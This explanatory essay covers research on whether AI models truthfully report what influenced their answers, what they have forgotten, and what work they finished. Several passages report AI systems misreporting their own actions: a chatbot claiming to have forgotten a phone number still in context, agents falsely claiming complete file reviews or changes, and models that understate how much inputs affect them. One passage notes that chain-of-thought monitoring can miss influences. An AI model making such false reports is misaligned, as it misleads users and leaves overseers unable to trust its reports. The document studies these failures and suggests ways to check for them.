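To say that something did not influence an answer is to say that the answer would have been the same without it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested such claims on ten models that handle images and text, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, and said which genres they would have named from each alone. The researchers then removed each input in turn. The models' claims implied that the summary alone would have been enough to produce the same answer, and the poster alone would not, in 48.8% of cases. When the researchers removed the inputs, this was true in 25.5%. The claims also implied that neither input would have been enough by itself in 14.3% of cases, compared with 38.0% in the researchers' test.

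The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which they gave a model only one input, asked what it would answer with both, and then supplied the missing one. The table shows how often the models predicted a change and how often their answers changed, as medians across models and missing inputs.

| Task | Predicted change | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film genres, from a summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
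| Parity of a function, from text and an image | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network, from text and an image | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed. The prompt may have encouraged models to predict too little change, since it included a hint that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this hint raised the median prediction for films from 10.3% to 32.0% in the two models that Javadov and colleagues retested. The film task also counted any difference in the set of genres as a change, but under a looser rule, answers still changed 62.9% of the time. In the main tests, all ten models answered without reasoning first. Two small Gemma 4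 models did no better overall when allowed to reason, and the other eight have not been tested with reasoning.

One user reported a similar failure with earlier messages in an informal test. GPT-4o kept identifying a car in heavily blurred pictures during a long conversation, but struggled with them in a new one. When the user asked whether it had used the earlier context, it said no. After the user pointed out the difference, it agreed that the context had helped. The second answer is no better evidence of introspection than the first, because the user had just supplied the explanation.

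### What "I have forgotten that" could mean

None of these experiments involved asking a model whether it had forgotten something, but they help to show what such a claim could be based on. After a verbal reset, a claim to have forgotten a fact is false if it means that the model no longer has it, and the model could check this against the conversation without introspection. If the software had removed every trace of a trip to Lisbon, the model would have no evidence that there had been a trip to forget unless someone told it.

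The claim might instead mean that the fact will not affect later answers. This is a prediction, since the model hasn't computed those answers yet, and Blandfort and Pawar's results give little reason to rely on it. If the claim means that the fact did not affect an earlier answer, a user can check by asking the same question without the fact, for example to a fresh copy of the model.

The model might also mean that it can find no trace of the fact in its own activations. Lindsey's results suggest that even a sincere report of this kind would be weak evidence. Suppose a model detects 20% of injected thoughts and never raises a false alarm, and a researcher injects a thought in half of the trials. When the model says "no":

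P(no injection | "no") = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56%

A "no" from the model raises the chance that there was no injection only from 50% to 56%. A "yes" would be strong evidence of an injection, but a claim to have forgotten is more like a "no".

Ramesh's method of excluding one exchange from a model's attention could help test a model's claim to have forgotten that exchange. Researchers could run the same conversation with the exchange available and with it excluded, and ask the model each time whether it had forgotten the exchange. If the rate of yes answers were the same in both cases, the answers would not depend on whether the model could use the exchange. No published test of this kind seems to exist.

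## What false reports of change mean for users and overseers

Most people who ask a chatbot to forget something can't compare its later answers with those it would have given without the information. They have to rely on its reply and whatever the settings show to judge whether the information is gone. In small studies, people often asked the chatbot itself to forget, and some then doubted its answer. People who rely on agents have a similar problem when an agent reports that work is finished.

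### What people do when they want a chatbot to forget

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 cases from 146 US adults who had told a chatbot something and later wanted it forgotten. They recruited only people with such an experience, so the cases don't show how common it is. The information was about health and money, but also loneliness, poor self-image and conflicts with other people. Some participants had repeatedly deleted the information or asked the chatbot to forget it, and still didn't know whether it was gone. Others had done nothing because they didn't know what would work.

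Xu and colleagues then watched 15 people use two versions of a chat app that the researchers had built, with replies generated by Google's Gemini. Each participant sent a prepared message about a fictional situation modelled on their own experience. The researchers then asked them to imagine that they didn't want the app to keep the information, and let them do whatever they thought would help.

In the ordinary version, seven of the 15 participants asked the chatbot to forget, delete or stop keeping the information. Only three found the page for managing memories, and two deleted the conversation. The other three tried something else in the chat or did nothing the researchers could clearly classify.

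One participant asked the chatbot to forget a phone number, and it said it had. When the participant asked for the number as a test, the chatbot claimed not to remember it. But the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." The doubt was sensible, because the number was probably still in the model's context too.

The second version, Fence, was designed to keep unwanted information out of long-term memory from the start. Participants chose which of 15 categories to protect, such as health or family. If a message fell into one of these, the software kept the whole conversation out of long-term memory and displayed a banner to tell the participant. The chatbot could still use the information within that conversation. The table shows the median ratings, on scales that differ between measures.

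| Measure | Ordinary version | Fence | Participants who rated Fence higher / the same / lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of how the app handles memory | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 |
| Trust in how the app handles memory | 3 | 4 | 10 / 3 / 2 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 |
| Mental effort | 4 | 3 | 2 / 6 / 7 |

The differences in understanding, trust and usability were statistically significant, but the difference in mental effort was not. All four measures were self-reported, so they don't show that participants understood the app correctly, and an inaccurate banner might have raised their trust just as much. In a separate test on 1,300 messages, the small model that sorts messages for Fence missed about 18% of the category labels assigned by human coders, and about 32% of the labels it assigned were wrong.

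Several participants wanted to check for themselves. One proposed opening a new chat and asking about two earlier conversations, one protected and one ordinary. Asking about both is better than asking only about the protected one, because a chatbot that recalls neither may just have a poor memory. The test could still miss a fact that influences replies without appearing in them.

Many people also doubt that deletion through the settings works. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) describes interviews with 18 women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen believed the company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted. One imagined she would have to type "Delete" as a prompt, but doubted that it would work. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*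 (2025) quotes a user who thought ChatGPT "actually hides" a deleted conversation.

Such doubts are reasonable, because ChatGPT disclosed facts in an average of 17.8% of replies after Jarin and colleagues deleted its chats and saved memories. But people can also be wrong about where the risk lies. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), participants misunderstood what it means for a chatbot to process data only on their device, and some feared that their intimate disclosures might appear in other users' chats.

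Distrust can keep people from getting help. Fifteen of the 18 women had withheld information from chatbots, and one had wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage but decided not to. Their privacy worries included advertising and government access, so doubts about deletion were probably only part of the reason.

### When an agent misreports its work

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described a failure in how an agent carried out a task. These posts described 6,623 separate failures. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it.

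The 10.3% is a share of reported failures, not of all tasks, and Mittal and colleagues say that they did not use Reddit to estimate how common failures are. The posts leave out false reports that users never noticed. The language model that sorted the posts also missed about a third of the failures that human coders found in a validation sample.

The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five of the 23 kinds of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to the share of participants who had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). Participants considered misreported actions both serious and hard to notice. In general, they expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Only 14 to 17 people judged each kind of failure, so the ratings for each are rough.

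When an agent misreported something, participants tended to check its work by hand. This is sensible, but it uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the software should show users direct evidence of what happened, such as screenshots or a short replay.

### What the law requires of companies

People in the European Union and California also have a legal right to request deletion. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people have an organisation erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent it relied on and it has no other legal ground for using the data. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask the businesses it covers to delete personal information collected from them. Both laws have exceptions, for example when another law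 requires the organisation to keep the data.

These duties fall on the company, and a chatbot saying "I've deleted that" isn't enough to meet them. Xu and colleagues point out that the GDPR doesn't specify how an assistant should turn conversations into long-term memories or show users that it has done so.

A false statement about deletion can also raise a consumer protection question. The US Federal Trade Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them. In 2023 the US government sued Amazon on the commission's behalf, alleging that the company had misled users of its Alexa voice assistant about deleting recordings and location data. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case, which also concerned children's privacy. The allegations were about the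 company's own statements, so the case doesn't establish whether the same rule covers statements a chatbot generates. If it does, a company could not defend itself just by showing that the model had no intention to deceive.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the company's public description of intended model behaviour around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that followed this rule would not claim to have deleted a fact that was still in the conversation. It could say, "I'll try not to bring that up, but it's still in this chat."

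*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new spec with the old one. A new section requires models to support human oversight, make their actions easy to follow and point out any evidence that oversight has failed. Another change lets users override the rule that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions.

The new guidance on context could make leftover information harder to notice. According to Mowshowitz's summary, models should use what they know about a user "silently or naturally" when possible. This spares users constant reminders of what the assistant remembers, but a user who thinks a fact is gone may get no sign that it still influences the replies.

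In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about what it has and hasn't done and about its mistakes, and not to lie about itself or its reasoning. Such rules describe what a developer wants, but models don't always follow them. Claude Opus 5, for example, falsely claimed to have done complete file reviews.

Developers can also reduce the need for such claims by controlling what the software stores. Xu and colleagues report that in August 2026 Anthropic introduced a setting that keeps topics such as health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory. OpenAI says that sensitive information may appear in ChatGPT's memory and recommends a temporary chat for anything people don't want used for personalization, but they have to think of this before they start the chat.

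### What evaluators and investigators can do

For an evaluator with several questions, starting a new conversation for each one is safer than telling the model to ignore the earlier ones. In Shnaidman's tests, removing the history worked far more reliably than asking the model to reset.

Opening a new conversation is not enough if the software puts old information back into it. The evaluator also has to turn off or empty long-term memory, restore any files an agent has changed, and confirm that the developer's instructions are the same in each run. Saving the exact text the model received helps, because a chat window may not show all of it. Fraile Navarro's agents lost their persona because a description that users would not normally see was missing.

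After an incident, investigators should record the user's instruction, the agent's report and the actual state of the system separately, with the time of each. They can then tell whether the agent reported success before the change took effect, or checked the wrong copy. Investigators should also inspect the system the command was meant to change, because a record of the command is not always enough, as Ash's reset showed.

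Xu and colleagues argue that the system, not the model, should record changes to memory, because a model's explanation can be plausible without matching what happened. They suggest recording which content triggered a rule, which category applied and what the software did. However, recording the content could preserve a copy of what the user wanted removed. An investigator would often need only an identifier for the message and the time of deletion.

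Overseers can't rule out that something in the context influenced a model just by reading its written reasoning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that a passing detail can change a model's choice without appearing in its reasoning. An investigator who suspects such an influence should compare repeated runs with and without the detail.

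An agent's own report is still useful as a lead. Checking the files, commands and accounts it mentions can be much quicker than searching a whole log. For example, Ash admitted early on that it had no command for deleting a message, which was a good reason to check its later report.

Claims of success need the most checking. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents opened every file in 366 of 1,140 runs, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of the others. Even if every one of the 366 complete runs ended with the same claim, the share of such claims that were true would be:

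366 / (366 + 409) = 47%

This figure applies only to those reviews, but it shows that a claim of success can be weak evidence when failures are common and agents often report them as successes. If an agent admits that it skipped some files, a reviewer can open them.

### What a fresh start loses

Removing everything also removes information that people want to keep. One participant in Xu and colleagues' study wanted the assistant to remember their professional background so they wouldn't have to explain it in every chat. Another had conversations with months or years of unrelated material, and thought it was "not ideal" to exclude a whole conversation because of one sensitive part. A third suggested redacting only the identifying details. Someone might also want an assistant to forget most of their health information but remember an allergy.

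Evaluators who test only in fresh conversations will miss some faults that appear only after a lot of text has built up, such as the shifts in opinion that Geng and colleagues measured. They need fresh conversations as a baseline, but they also need to test the model in long conversations like those in which people use it. After an incident, investigators should save a protected copy of the conversation before anyone clears it, because they may need it to find out what influenced the agent.
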